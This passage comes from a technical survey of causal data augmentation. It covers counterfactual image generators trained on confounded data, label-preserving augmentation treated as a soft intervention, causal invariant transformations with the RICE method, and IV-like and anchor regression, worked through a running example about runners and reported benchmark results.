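The undirected design does leak, since the age error was still about 3 years when the generators were given a specific age to produce. The leakage had almost no effect on average accuracy, probably because the experiment created a false link with sex, which is outside the causal graph, so the direction of the graph's arrows had little to do with the problem.

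Leakage did affect the performance gap between age groups. Patients with effusion in these data are about four years older on average than those without. When the undirected design changes a patient from sick to healthy, it therefore tends to make the patient younger too, and the added images strengthen the link between age and disease. On data from another source, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without synthetic images. Adding new images from the causal design reduced it to 0.052, compared with 0.055 for the deterministic design and 0.070 for the undirected one.

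Using a causal graph also did not guarantee edits free of unintended changes. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed lung size, which should not affect effusion, the causal and deterministic designs still added or removed effusion in about 31% of images. The image generator had learned the two features together, so setting the right inputs did not separate them in the image.

New images were better on average for training the classifier than counterfactuals of real patients. Counterfactuals tended to do better when all the training images had labels, probably because they looked more realistic, but with few labels they were too similar to one another. Covering a wide range of cases evidently mattered more for this classifier than preserving a particular patient's identity.

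Neither approach could supply information that the data lacked. At a bias level of 1, every man was healthy and every woman had effusion. The AUC was 50.3% without augmentation and 52.7% with causal counterfactuals, barely better than chance. The generator was trained on no images of men with effusion, so it could not learn to distinguish features of the disease from features of the patient's sex.

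The causal design also depends on having the right graph. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the graph's arrows in a separate test on coloured digits, the causal design did about as badly as the worse of the other two designs for each change. They suggest that people who are unsure of the graph may be better off with one of the simpler designs.

### Generators that learn the confounding

A generator trained on confounded data can reproduce the association that augmentation should remove. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that generating counterfactuals becomes harder as confounding increases. To address this, they added training terms that help an image-translation model distinguish the features it should change from those it should preserve.

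In a follow-up, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, asked which features a generator needs to change. They assume that hidden confounders link the features of an image, such as a digit's shape and its colour, and that these features do not affect each other. They measure confounding between two features as

confounding = 2 · I(shape; colour)

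where I is the *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one feature gives no clue to the other. Choosing the shape at random makes the mutual information zero for every other feature at once. There is no need to intervene on the colour, the background and the texture separately. The label has to follow the new shape, so this is an image version of reversing a review's verdict.

The generator must be able to draw a 7 in a colour that sevens rarely have, so Reddy and colleagues trained their generators only on images that broke the usual pairing of digit and colour. Finding those images requires knowing the pairing, so the method does not entirely avoid having to identify the spurious features.

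Experiments tested several types of generator on three datasets of confounded digits and one dataset of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour. The test sets had no confounding.

| Training method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
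| Changing the spurious features (CycleGAN) | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| Changing one feature (GAN) | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Changing one feature (VAE) | 69.3% | 51.6% | 31.9% | 91.3% |
| Changing one feature (diffusion model) | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

Changing one feature was clearly better than ordinary training only when the images came from the diffusion model, the type of generator that Stable Diffusion also uses. With a GAN, an older type, it was worse than ordinary training on every dataset. Image quality therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of intervention, but the comparison cannot properly separate the two because each generator was used with only one kind of intervention.

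Making all the features independent would be a mistake if one of them affects another. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, built a dataset of images of the digits 0 and 1 in which the digit influences the background colour and a hidden variable influences both. Setting the digit by intervention gives a blue background in 40% of images of 0 and 60% of images of 1. Three ordinary generators trained on the confounded images reproduced the confounding, with blue backgrounds in 58–61% of images of 0 and 77–81% of images of 1.

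Better image quality would not fix this, because the confounded images are compatible with a range of effects. For the digit 1, the proportion of blue backgrounds after an intervention could be anywhere from 42% to 88%. Chen and colleagues therefore train several generators that fit the observed images about equally well but imply different effects. Four of these generators gave between 54% and 83% blue for the digit 1, which includes the true 60%. For the digit 0, they gave between 49% and 72%, which excludes the true 40%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to cover every possible effect, so the spread of its images can understate the uncertainty.

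## When does keeping the label turn an augmentation into an intervention?

Rotating a photograph of a cat requires no editor, image generator or causal graph. Akbar and colleagues (2025) claim that inputs transformed in this way, with their original labels kept, are indistinguishable from data generated under an intervention on the treatment.

### The same data from another world

Their model has two equations:

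X = τ(Y, C, NX)

Y = f(X) + ε(C) + NY

Here τ is the rule that produces the treatment, C is the hidden confounder, and NX and NY are independent noise. The confounder adds ε(C) to the outcome. A transformation turns x into gx, where g is the *augmentation parameter*, such as an angle of rotation. *Outcome invariance* means f(gx) = f(x) for every x and g. The analyst draws a random value G for each row, independently of everything else, and replaces (X, Y) with (GX, Y).

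In a hypothetical second world, the rule for the treatment is Gτ instead of τ. The treatment arises as usual, but someone applies G to it before it takes effect. We assume for now that Y does not affect X, and that both worlds have the same values of C, NX, NY and G.

1. The treatment in the second world is GX, where X is the treatment in the first.
2. The outcome in the second world is f(GX) + ε(C) + NY.
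3. By outcome invariance, this equals f(X) + ε(C) + NY, which is Y.

The second world therefore produces the pair (GX, Y), the same pair as the analyst's augmented row. This holds for every draw, so the two sets of pairs have the same distribution.

The result still holds if the outcome feeds back into the treatment, for example when a good race encourages a runner to train more. Transforming the treatment doesn't change the outcome, so the feedback is the same as before and the loop settles at the same Y. For this case, Akbar and colleagues assume that the original loop settles at a unique point and that the transformation is continuous.

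In the runners example, keenness is the hidden confounder, and gear spending (X2) does not affect performance (Y). Adding a random amount G to X2 is therefore outcome-invariant. A runner with X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and Y = 3 becomes one with X1 = 1, X2 = 1 + G and Y = 3. The rows would be the same if a sponsor randomly raised or cut each runner's gear budget.

The analyst needs a symmetry of f and a reason to believe that the noise is additive. The proof does not use the form of τ or f, or the value of C, so the analyst does not need fitted structural equations, a graph of the features inside X, or extra variables such as domain labels.

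### The confounder stays where it was

An earlier workshop version, *Symmetry as Intervention; Causal Estimation with Data Augmentation*, calls augmentation with known symmetries equivalent to interventions on the treatment. The 2025 paper more precisely calls it a soft intervention. Setting X to a fixed value would cut its link to keenness, but the sponsor leaves that link in place. Keen runners still train more and tend to own more gear, although gear is now a weaker clue to keenness.

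In their 2026 paper, Akbar and colleagues prove that a random transformation can never make the treatment more informative about the hidden confounder. If the variables in the runners example are normally distributed, training and gear together account for 2/3 of the variance in keenness. Adding noise of variance 1 to gear reduces this share to 3/5. As the noise variance grows, the share approaches 1/2, which is what training accounts for alone.

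Statisticians who study treatments over time call what the sponsor does a *modified treatment policy*. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) distinguishes such a policy, which depends on the treatment a unit would otherwise have received, from a *static* intervention, which gives everyone the same treatment. A modified treatment policy may also include a random element, which here is G.

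A unit's *natural value* is the treatment it would have received anyway, which is harder to know when treatment unfolds in stages. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) explains that the natural value equals the recorded one at the first stage, but not necessarily later. A runner who gets free shoes in January may buy less in February than the records show. An analyst who transforms a whole year of recorded purchases is therefore simulating a sponsor who changes them after the year is over, which no real sponsor could do.

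*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) would not call this a soft intervention. In that paper, a soft intervention can respond only to a variable's causes, and a policy that acts on the natural value is a "counterfactual intervention", because the natural value also reflects the unit's own noise. Here, the sponsor has to know what this particular runner was going to spend, including any part that her keenness doesn't explain.

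### Does this avoid counterfactuals?

Akbar and colleagues write that outcome invariance "suffices for treatment intervention robustness without invoking counterfactuals". This is true of the calculation, which doesn't require inferring a unit's noise, changing an equation and recomputing the outcome.

But under their assumptions, the augmented row is still a counterfactual. The additive rule, y + f(x') − f(x), gives y when x' = gx. That label already reflects the runner's keenness and luck, so nobody has to estimate them. Mohebbi and colleagues had to fit a predictor and compute residuals only because their method also changes features that affect the outcome.

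von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, interpret ordinary image augmentation in just this way. They treat an image as the product of its content, such as the type of object, and its style, such as the colours, where content may influence style. An augmented image is then the one that would have arisen if something had randomly disturbed the style while all the original noise stayed the same. Their setting has no outcome variable, since the aim is to learn from unlabelled images, but the reasoning about the image carries over.

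Label-preserving augmentation is therefore a special case of counterfactual augmentation in which the counterfactual outcome is known in advance. The remaining question is which assumptions that knowledge requires.

### When the average hides what happens to individuals

The definition of outcome invariance mentions only f, which is an average over everyone. Without additive noise, that is not enough. Let U be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and suppose that

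X = U

Y = X·U

For example, X could be a runner's choice between two training plans, U the plan that suits them, and Y +1 if they improve and −1 if they get worse. All the runners choose the plan that suits them, so they all improve. Whichever plan a coach assigned to everyone, half would improve and half would get worse. The outcome function f is therefore 0 for both plans, so switching plans satisfies f(gx) = f(x).

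Now let a coin toss decide whether to switch each runner's plan.

| Data | Outcomes | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1 for everyone | 1 |
| Augmented: random half switched on paper, labels kept | 1 for everyone | 1 |
| Random half really switched | 1 if not switched, −1 if switched | 0 |
| Everyone really switched | −1 for everyone | −1 |
| Everyone put on the same plan | 1 for half, −1 for half | 0 |

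Regression on the augmented data predicts an outcome of 1 for both plans, so its causal excess risk is 1, the same as without augmentation. Regression on data in which plans were actually switched at random would predict 0 for both plans, which equals f. The augmentation therefore does not simulate the intervention, even though f has the required symmetry.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks the assumption of additive noise, but it shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption. If noise is additive, a change of treatment has the same effect on everybody, so an average effect of zero means zero for each individual. Akbar and colleagues therefore made an assumption about individual counterfactuals when they chose this equation for Y.

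Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, traces the old distinction between the two kinds of "no effect" to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher. Neyman proposed testing whether the average effect is zero, and Fisher proposed testing whether the effect is zero for every unit. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the other way round. If a treatment has no effect on any unit, a statistician can reshuffle the treatments on paper and leave every outcome as it was. Label-preserving augmentation does the same when it changes the treatment in an example and keeps the label.

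Neyman's weaker hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, is sometimes enough for Fisher's test to be valid. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no outcomes in several kinds of randomised experiment, including those with two groups of equal size, where the test compares the groups' averages.

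The augmentation would also work for the training plans if the runners had picked them by tossing a coin, without regard to U. Half of those on each plan would then improve. Switching plans on paper would give each switched runner the wrong label, but the mix of outcomes for each plan would be right, as with the relabelled coins earlier.

Unchanged outcomes for every individual are sufficient but not necessary for matching the distribution. It is enough that the people who would naturally receive treatment x would have the same mix of outcomes under gx as under x. This condition is still counterfactual, because it concerns what people who received one treatment would have experienced under another. A trial that only assigns treatments at random could not test it, because the trial would also need to record which treatment each participant would have chosen.

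It is hard to see how rotating pictures of cats could change individual labels while leaving the average label unchanged. That possibility deserves much more attention with drugs or training plans, where people often choose what suits them.

### Outcomes that depend on one feature of the input

Additive noise is one way to guarantee that individual outcomes stay the same, but there are others. Akbar and colleagues treat the image in the coloured-digits test as a cause of its label. The digit determines a true label, low or high, and noise flips this label a quarter of the time. The resulting label influences the colour of the image. Flipping is not additive noise, since it raises some labels and lowers others. But recolouring a digit does not change its label, because the label depends on the image only through the digit.

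Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, had already built a theory on this kind of structure. Their model is

Y = m(φ(X), η)

where φ(X) is the *causal feature*, such as the outline of the animal in a photo, and η is noise that is independent of φ(X). The function m can combine the two in any way. A *causal invariant transformation* is a T for which φ(T(x)) = φ(x) at every x. Applying one leaves each unit's outcome unchanged whether or not the noise is additive. Switching training plans does not qualify, because there the plan itself is the causal feature.

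They want a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error over all domains that obey this equation with the same φ, m and noise distribution. Everything else about X may vary between domains. Cows may stand on grass in one domain and sand in another, and features outside φ(X) may even be correlated with η. Their main theorem shows that data from a single domain are enough to find this predictor. Among all predictors that satisfy h(T(x)) = h(x) for every causal invariant transformation T, the one with the lowest average error in that domain also has the lowest worst-case error over all the domains.

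The proof has two main steps. First, a predictor with this property must make the same prediction for any two inputs with the same causal feature, so it can depend only on φ(X). Second, φ(X) and Y have the same relationship in every domain, because η is independent of φ(X) and its distribution never changes. In a domain where every other feature is uninformative, no predictor could do better than the best one that uses only φ(X).

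A *causal essential set* of transformations is enough, meaning a set from which one can build a finite chain between any two inputs that share a causal feature. If the full set of transformations consists of rotations by whole degrees, a rotation of one degree is an essential set, since repeating it gives all the others. For the runners' gear, shifts of every size would be enough, but a shift of exactly one unit would not, because repeating it never changes a spending level of 0 to 0.5.

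This condition is hard to meet for photographs, because changing the background would have to be enough to turn any image into any other with the same relevant outline. People can also be wrong about which transformations qualify. Wang and colleagues give rotation and flipping as examples for handwritten digits, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, which changes the label.

They also prove that the complete set of invariant transformations determines the causal feature, up to relabelling its values, so someone who knew them all would know, in principle, exactly what about the input matters. The practical advantage is that some of these transformations are easy to identify. Most people can tell that an image of a cow still shows a cow when the background changes, even though they could not write a formula that finds the cow's outline from the pixels.

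The theorem requires that nothing confound the causal feature. This assumption fails in the running example because keenness affects how much the runners train, so the best predictor that ignores gear is the same (3/2)·x1 that gear swapping produced. If keenness affected only gear spending and performance, that predictor would be the correct x1. The model of Akbar and colleagues allows confounding of the causal feature but doesn't guarantee that f is recoverable.

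### RICE: penalising disagreement

Instead of training on transformed inputs with their old labels, Wang and colleagues compare the predictions for an input and its transformed versions. Their algorithm, RICE, minimises

average loss on the original data + λ · average over examples of the largest gap between h(x) and h(T(x))

where the largest gap is taken over the available transformations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The published pseudocode has the wrong sign on the penalty's gradient, which would push the predictions apart.)

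The first test used digits whose foreground and background colours were linked to the digit during training but random during testing. The transformation turned each coloured image into its black-and-white original. The other tests used PACS, which has four artistic styles, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. For these, Wang and colleagues trained image-translation models to convert pictures from one training domain to another. The table shows test accuracy, including that of the best of five other methods.

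| Test | Ordinary training | Best other method | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.3% | 28.1% | 96.9% |
| PACS, average | 85.5% | 84.6% | 88.4% |
| PACS, hardest style | 79.3% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| VLCS, average | 77.5% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

On the digit task, ordinary training did barely better than guessing among ten digits, even though all the methods had the black-and-white images in their training data. Only RICE used which coloured image matched which original. But the transformation removed the misleading feature completely, so the researchers had effectively specified that colour was irrelevant, and such a precise transformation is seldom available in real applications.

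On PACS, Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary training with the translated images added. Average accuracy was 85.7%, almost the same as without them, so the gain seems to come from the penalty. The VLCS gain is small, and the figures for the other methods come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up could explain some of it.

RICE did badly when Akbar and colleagues tried it on the light-sensor data, where a hidden variable affects both the recorded pixels and the voltage. On a scale where the true f scores 0 and a constant prediction of the average outcome scores 0.5, RICE scored about 0.96 to 0.97 with various transformations, compared with 0.83 for ordinary regression. Confounding of the causal feature may partly explain this. But the comparison is weak evidence against the penalty itself, because four other methods designed for multiple domains scored about as badly, and Akbar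 and colleagues gave RICE only a fraction of the original rows to offset the several copies it makes of each.

### Which treatments are within reach

Data alone cannot determine f outside the observed range, but outcome invariance can extend it as far as the transformations reach. If gear makes no difference, then f(1, 100) = f(1, 1), even if no runner has ever spent 100 units. The symmetry serves as the extra assumption that Christiansen and colleagues called for.

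Nothing outside that range changes. Neither shifting gear nor swapping it adds information about what training does. Similarly, rotating images can make a classifier robust to tilted cameras, but it can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

A real experiment can also produce a result that the person running it didn't expect, but here we assume that every simulated intervention has zero effect. We learn nothing new about gear from the sponsor's random budgets.

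## Does treating the augmentation as an instrument help further?

Plain augmentation keeps the transformed treatments but discards the record of which transformation each row received. Akbar and colleagues propose using that record too. In the runners example, where a sponsor randomly raises or cuts gear budgets, the record is a list of those changes. Economists call random variation of this kind an *instrumental variable* and use it to remove the bias from hidden confounding.

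### A lottery for training

Suppose a running club draws lots for places at a training camp. Let Z be 1 for winners and −1 for losers, and add it to the equation for training, so that X1 = C + N1 + Z. On average, winners train 2 units more than losers and race 2 units better. The draw is independent of keenness, and the camp affects racing only through training, so the whole difference in racing is due to training. Dividing 2 by 2 gives the true effect, 1. Regressing performance on training alone would still give an estimate that is too high, 4/3.

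*Two-stage least squares* extends this calculation to several variables:

1. Regress the treatment on the instrument, and compute the treatment that the instrument predicts for each row. Here that is 1 for winners and −1 for losers.
2. Regress the outcome on the predicted treatment.

The second stage uses only variation that came from the lottery, so keenness cannot distort it. Akbar and colleagues list four conditions for a valid instrument:

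- It is related to the treatment.
- It affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- It is independent of the hidden causes of the outcome.
- It carries information about the outcome.

Textbooks rarely mention the last condition, because an instrument that changes the treatment will normally change the outcome as well.

### A lottery for gear

The augmentation parameter, G, is the sponsor's random change to each gear budget. It meets the first three conditions because it changes gear spending, it could affect performance only through gear, and the analyst draws it independently of everything else. It fails the fourth because gear has no effect on performance. Any outcome-invariant augmentation fails this condition, since a transformation that doesn't change the outcome cannot carry information about it.

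Let G have mean 0 and variance 1, and consider a predictor b1·x1 + b2·x2. Instrumental-variable regression requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome at every value of G. Average performance is 0 at every value of G and the average prediction is b2·G, so the two match whenever b2 = 0, whatever the value of b1. The coefficients (1, 0) and (100, 0) are therefore equally good solutions. This lottery shows that gear has no effect but provides no information about the effect of training.

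In their 2026 paper, Akbar and colleagues call such an instrument valid but *incomplete*. The 2025 paper calls it *IV-like*.

### Adding ordinary regression

Among all these solutions, one could choose the one that best fits the observed outcomes. *IV-like regression* does roughly this by minimising

E[(Y − E[h(GX) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(GX))²]

The first term is the instrument risk, which compares the outcome with the average prediction for each transformation. The second is the ordinary squared error on the augmented data. The positive number α sets the balance between them, and a very large α gives plain augmentation.

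For linear predictors, the solution has a closed form. The analyst regresses the treatment and the outcome on G to estimate the part of each that G predicts, multiplies that part by √(1 + α) and the remainder by √α, and adds the two together. Ordinary regression of the rescaled outcome on the rescaled treatment then gives the solution.

Akbar and colleagues also prove that, for linear models with additive augmentation, IV-like regression minimises the largest error over a set of fixed transformations. A smaller α makes this set larger. With G of variance 1 and α = 1/3, the set contains every uniform change to the gear budget between −2 and 2, so the regression gives the best linear predictor if someone picks the most damaging change in that range.

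### The same result from more noise

In this linear setting, stronger ordinary augmentation can replace the instrument. The predictor is b·x = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …, and the augmentation adds independent noise G to the treatment. All variables, including G, have mean 0.

1. At a given G, the average prediction is b·G. The recorded outcome is independent of G, so the instrument risk is Var(Y) + E[(b·G)²].
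2. The ordinary risk on the augmented data is E[(Y − b·X)²] + E[(b·G)²].
3. Multiplying the ordinary risk by α, adding the instrument risk and dividing by α gives

E[(Y − b·X)²] + (1 + 1/α) · E[(b·G)²] + a constant

Plain augmentation minimises the same expression with 1 in place of 1 + 1/α. IV-like regression is therefore plain augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. In both cases, the noise acts as a *ridge penalty*, a term that grows with the squared coefficients, but only along the augmented directions. In the runners example, the penalty applies to b2².

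The theory for the two methods is therefore nearly the same. In the linear additive case, plain augmentation with an exact symmetry never increases the causal excess risk, and neither does adding more noise, so the same guarantee covers IV-like regression. The table shows the runners example with gear noise of variance 1.

| Method | Training coefficient | Gear coefficient | Causal excess risk | Squared distance from (1, 0) |
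|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Plain augmentation | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.560 | 0.200 |
| IV-like, α = 1 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.531 | 0.204 |
| IV-like, α = 1/3 | 1.45 | 0.09 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| IV-like, α = 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.04 | 0.502 | 0.232 |
| Limit as α approaches 0 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The causal excess risk falls towards 1/2, the same limit that gear swapping reached.

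The last column gives the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, which equals the excess risk if someone sets training and gear independently, each with variance 1. On this measure, plain augmentation is better than any of the IV-like versions, and the IV-like version with α = 0.1 is worse than ordinary regression. The guarantee does not cover this measure, although the 2025 paper uses it in two of its three sets of experiments.

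Other augmentations have no noise level to increase. Rotations, for example, cannot go beyond a full circle. Akbar and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that, if the model class is rich enough, plain augmentation already produces a fully invariant predictor when the transformations are drawn uniformly from a complete set, such as all rotations. That predictor also minimises the instrument risk, so adding the instrument changes nothing. The method has more room to help when the transformations are limited, such as small tilts.

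Even then, the instrument risk can miss changes in individual predictions, because it depends only on the average prediction for each transformation. Suppose a change of hue raises the predictions for half the images and lowers them by the same amount for the rest. The average stays the same, so the instrument risk does not penalise these shifts. RICE, which compares each image with its transformed versions, would penalise them.

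### Anchor regression

IV-like regression is closely related to an older method. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, wanted predictors that would survive moderate changes between, say, laboratories or time periods. They call the recorded source of variation an *anchor*. Their method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and minimises

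E[remainder²] + γ · E[predicted part²]

Anchor regression with γ = 1 is ordinary regression, and as γ grows without limit it becomes instrumental-variable (IV) regression, provided the IV problem has a unique solution. For linear predictors, IV-like regression is anchor regression with γ = 1 + 1/α and the augmentation parameter as the anchor. Their closed forms also agree, apart from an overall scale.

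With the training-camp lottery as the anchor, γ = 5 gives a training coefficient of 8/7, between the regression estimate of 4/3 and the true effect of 1. Among linear predictors, the one with this coefficient has the lowest worst-case error if a later intervention shifts everyone's training by up to √5, or about 2.2 units.

*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) traces an equivalent form of the formula further back, to the k-class estimators of the 1950s. Economists used these mainly to make two-stage least squares less variable. They moved from the instrumental-variable estimate towards ordinary regression, while anchor regression moves in the opposite direction.

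*Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that anchor regression is also well defined when there are too few instruments for two-stage least squares, but that its purpose is not to infer a causal parameter. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) shows that the limit for an anchor with two values is least squares under a constraint. The last row of the runners table has the same form, since it is the best fit among predictors that ignore gear.

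Akbar and colleagues add a new source of anchors. Rothenhäusler's method needs a recorded variable, such as the laboratory where each sample came from, whereas an analyst who knows a symmetry can generate an anchor at random. But unlike a real lottery, a generated anchor provides no new information about the outcome function.

### Anchor data augmentation

The similarly named ADA, which did better than CRDA on house prices earlier, uses anchors for a different purpose. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, sort the rows into clusters and use the clusters as anchors. They then move each row towards or away from the centre of its cluster:

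new value = cluster average + (old value − cluster average) / √γ

The formula applies to the outcome as well as the inputs. If a cluster has an average input of 4 and an average outcome of 10, then γ = 4 changes a row with input 6 and outcome 13 to input 5 and outcome 11.5. The method draws γ at random around 1, so some rows move towards their cluster's average and others move away from it.

ADA assumes that the relationship between input and outcome is nearly linear within each cluster, and does not require the outcome to stay the same. It reduced the root-mean-square error by about 14% on two of eight datasets, one for predicting noise from aircraft wings and the other for predicting players' skill in a strategy game. Most of the other gains were small. Schneider and colleagues' table shows the error rising from 0.164 to 0.175 on a set of altered clothing images, although they write that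 they found no case where the method was detrimental.

These clusters are not instruments in the earlier sense. Keen runners train more and buy more gear, so a clustering algorithm would tend to group them together, making cluster membership related to the confounder. Moving the rows along the observed trend also keeps any part of that trend that comes from confounding. ADA may improve prediction from small samples, but there is no reason to expect it to recover a treatment effect.

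### Simulated data

Akbar and colleagues first tested their method on simulated linear data with 32 inputs and 2,048 samples. They drew the true coefficients and the confounding at random, then added noise in the 31 directions that do not affect the outcome. Errors are on the same scale as the earlier RICE results, where the true effect scores 0 and a constant prediction scores 0.5.

They varied three settings:

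- **Strength of confounding.** Ordinary regression got worse as confounding increased. Plain augmentation was closer to the true effect, and IV-like regression was closer still. Using the instrument alone was unstable and generally did badly.
- **Strength of the augmentation.** More noise improved the estimates, with diminishing returns. IV-like regression had little advantage over plain augmentation when the noise was very weak or very strong.
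- **The balance α.** Intermediate values between 0.00001 and 100,000 worked best.

The second result fits the equivalence derived above. Once the noise is strong, multiplying its variance makes little difference. When the noise is very weak, only a tiny α can multiply its variance enough to matter. But a tiny α makes the method rely heavily on the instrument, so in a finite sample it fits the small chance correlations between G and the outcome. Someone who knows the noise variance could avoid this by adding the ridge penalty directly to ordinary regression, without any random draws.

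The simulation also favors augmentation. Knowing all 31 irrelevant directions leaves only one relevant direction, so the analyst knows the true coefficients except for their overall size and sign. Results were similar in two versions meant to be harder, one that kept each irrelevant direction with probability 2/3 and another where the outcome fed back into the treatment.

### The optical device

Real data with a known hidden confounder are rare, because hidden confounders have usually not been recorded. In 2018, Janzing and Schölkopf built a device that produces such data. A laptop screen shows images of 3 × 3 pixels, a webcam records them as the treatment, and a light sensor produces a voltage as the outcome. A random signal controls two lights, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. The signal is therefore a physical confounder, which the researchers recorded but could withhold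 from the methods they tested.

Akbar and colleagues used 12 datasets of 1,000 samples each from the device. They obtained the "true" effect by regressing the voltage on both the image and the confounder, then removing the confounder's part. This benchmark is therefore an estimate, and it assumes that the contributions of the image and the confounder add together.

The table gives the average error for four choices of augmentation. The three IV-like variants differ in how α is chosen, and each column shows the best of the three.

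| Method | Flips and rotations | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Plain augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| Best IV-like variant | 0.619 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Instrument only | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.646 | – |

Augmentation clearly helped, but the case for also treating it as an instrument is weak. The paper says that IV-like regression "dominates" plain augmentation, but plain augmentation had a lower average than the best IV-like variant in two of the table's four columns. No IV-like result has the table's mark for beating both ordinary regression and plain augmentation by more than the standard error.

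This does not prove that the two methods are equally good. The standard errors are about 0.08, largely because the 12 datasets differ so much. Comparing the methods dataset by dataset would be a more sensitive test.

The pattern across the columns fits the earlier theory. Flips, rotations and shuffles form complete sets, so if the researchers drew them roughly uniformly, plain augmentation already provided nearly all the benefit of treating them as an instrument. Gaussian noise is the only case where lowering α works like increasing the dose, and the IV-like variants gained most there.

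But that gain may have little to do with symmetry. In the main experiment, the noise had a tenth of the pixels' covariance, so it affected every direction, including overall brightness, which presumably does affect a light sensor. For a linear predictor, this noise just shrinks the coefficients, multiplying them all by 0.91 under plain augmentation and by 0.48 under IV-like regression with α = 0.1. Most of the fitted predictors included squared terms, so this calculation is only a rough guide. In 2026, Akbar and colleagues used the same device with brightness changes that sum to zero across the pixels, which are easier to defend as a symmetry.

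Shrinkage could help here because ordinary regression was so far off. A score of 0.827 on one dataset would mean an excess error nearly five times that of a constant prediction. No method in the full comparison averaged below 0.5, so none did better on this scale than ignoring the image. On this benchmark, augmentation removed much of the harm from confounding but did not produce a useful estimate of the effect.

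The good scores of invariant causal prediction may have a similar explanation. The method keeps only inputs whose relationship with the outcome is stable across environments, and if it finds none, it can predict only a constant. In the first two columns, its scores were close to 0.5 and varied little between datasets, as would be expected if it often found none.

### Coloured digits

The third test used coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an artificial shortcut. Its creators label the digits 0 to 4 as low and 5 to 9 as high, then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour each image to match its noisy label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model that reads shapes perfectly therefore gets 75% right in both training and the test, while a model that uses only colour does better in training but gets 10% right in the test.

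Akbar and colleagues made slight random changes to each image's hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. For this test, they replaced the instrument risk in IV-like regression with a simpler penalty on correlation between the prediction errors and G. Plain augmentation did substantially better than ordinary training. IV-like regression was competitive with the best methods designed for changing environments, and the version that chose α by cross-validation did best overall.

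Whether this counts as estimating a treatment effect depends on which causal account one accepts. In the usual account, the label helps to produce the image, so the problem is anticausal and the treatment effect is zero. Akbar and colleagues instead treat the image as a cause of its label, with the label feeding back into the colour. This loop settles because the colour does not alter the digit's shape. Under their account, setting the image to x gives an average label of 0.25 + 0.5·f(x), where f(x) is 1 for high digits and 0 for low ones. Rounding this average recovers the true label, so classifying the digits correctly amounts to estimating a causal effect.

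Both accounts produce the same images and labels, so the data cannot distinguish them. The loop is mathematically sound, but it does not describe how the files are made, since the program assigns the labels before it adds colour. In the loop, the misleading correlation comes from feedback rather than from a hidden common cause of image and label. For their 2026 paper, Akbar and colleagues built a new version in which a hidden variable both tints the image and corrupts the label.

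### Choosing α without an experiment

An analyst with interventional data could try several values of α and keep the one that predicts best when someone sets the treatment. Without such data, Akbar and colleagues suggest three other rules:

- **Cross-validation** holds out 20% of the rows and selects the value that does best on them.
- **Level cross-validation** holds out 20% of the values of G, so that it tests the predictor on transformations it has not seen.
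- **Confounder correction** estimates the length of the true coefficient vector from observational data, using a method by Janzing that requires a further assumption about the confounding. It then picks the α that gives a vector of about that length.

All three worked reasonably well on the optical device, with similar scores. The researchers acknowledge that cross-validation within one distribution may seem unprincipled when the aim is to predict under another. If ordinary prediction error is the validation score, cross-validation with enough data will select the largest candidate α, because plain augmentation fits the augmented data best.

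The choice of range can hide this problem. In the simulated and optical experiments, the search covered α values from 0.0001 to 1. Since α = 1 already doubles the variance of additive noise, IV-like regression always had at least twice the effective noise variance of the plain augmentation it was compared with. A fairer comparison would also tune the noise level of plain augmentation.

Confounder correction can also favor the wrong α. In the runners example, the true vector, (1, 0), has a squared length of 1. Plain augmentation gives a squared length of 2.00, and IV-like regression gives 2.06 with α = 1 and 2.19 with α = 0.1. Even if the true length were known exactly, matching it as closely as possible would therefore mean choosing the largest α available, although a smaller α gives a lower causal excess risk.

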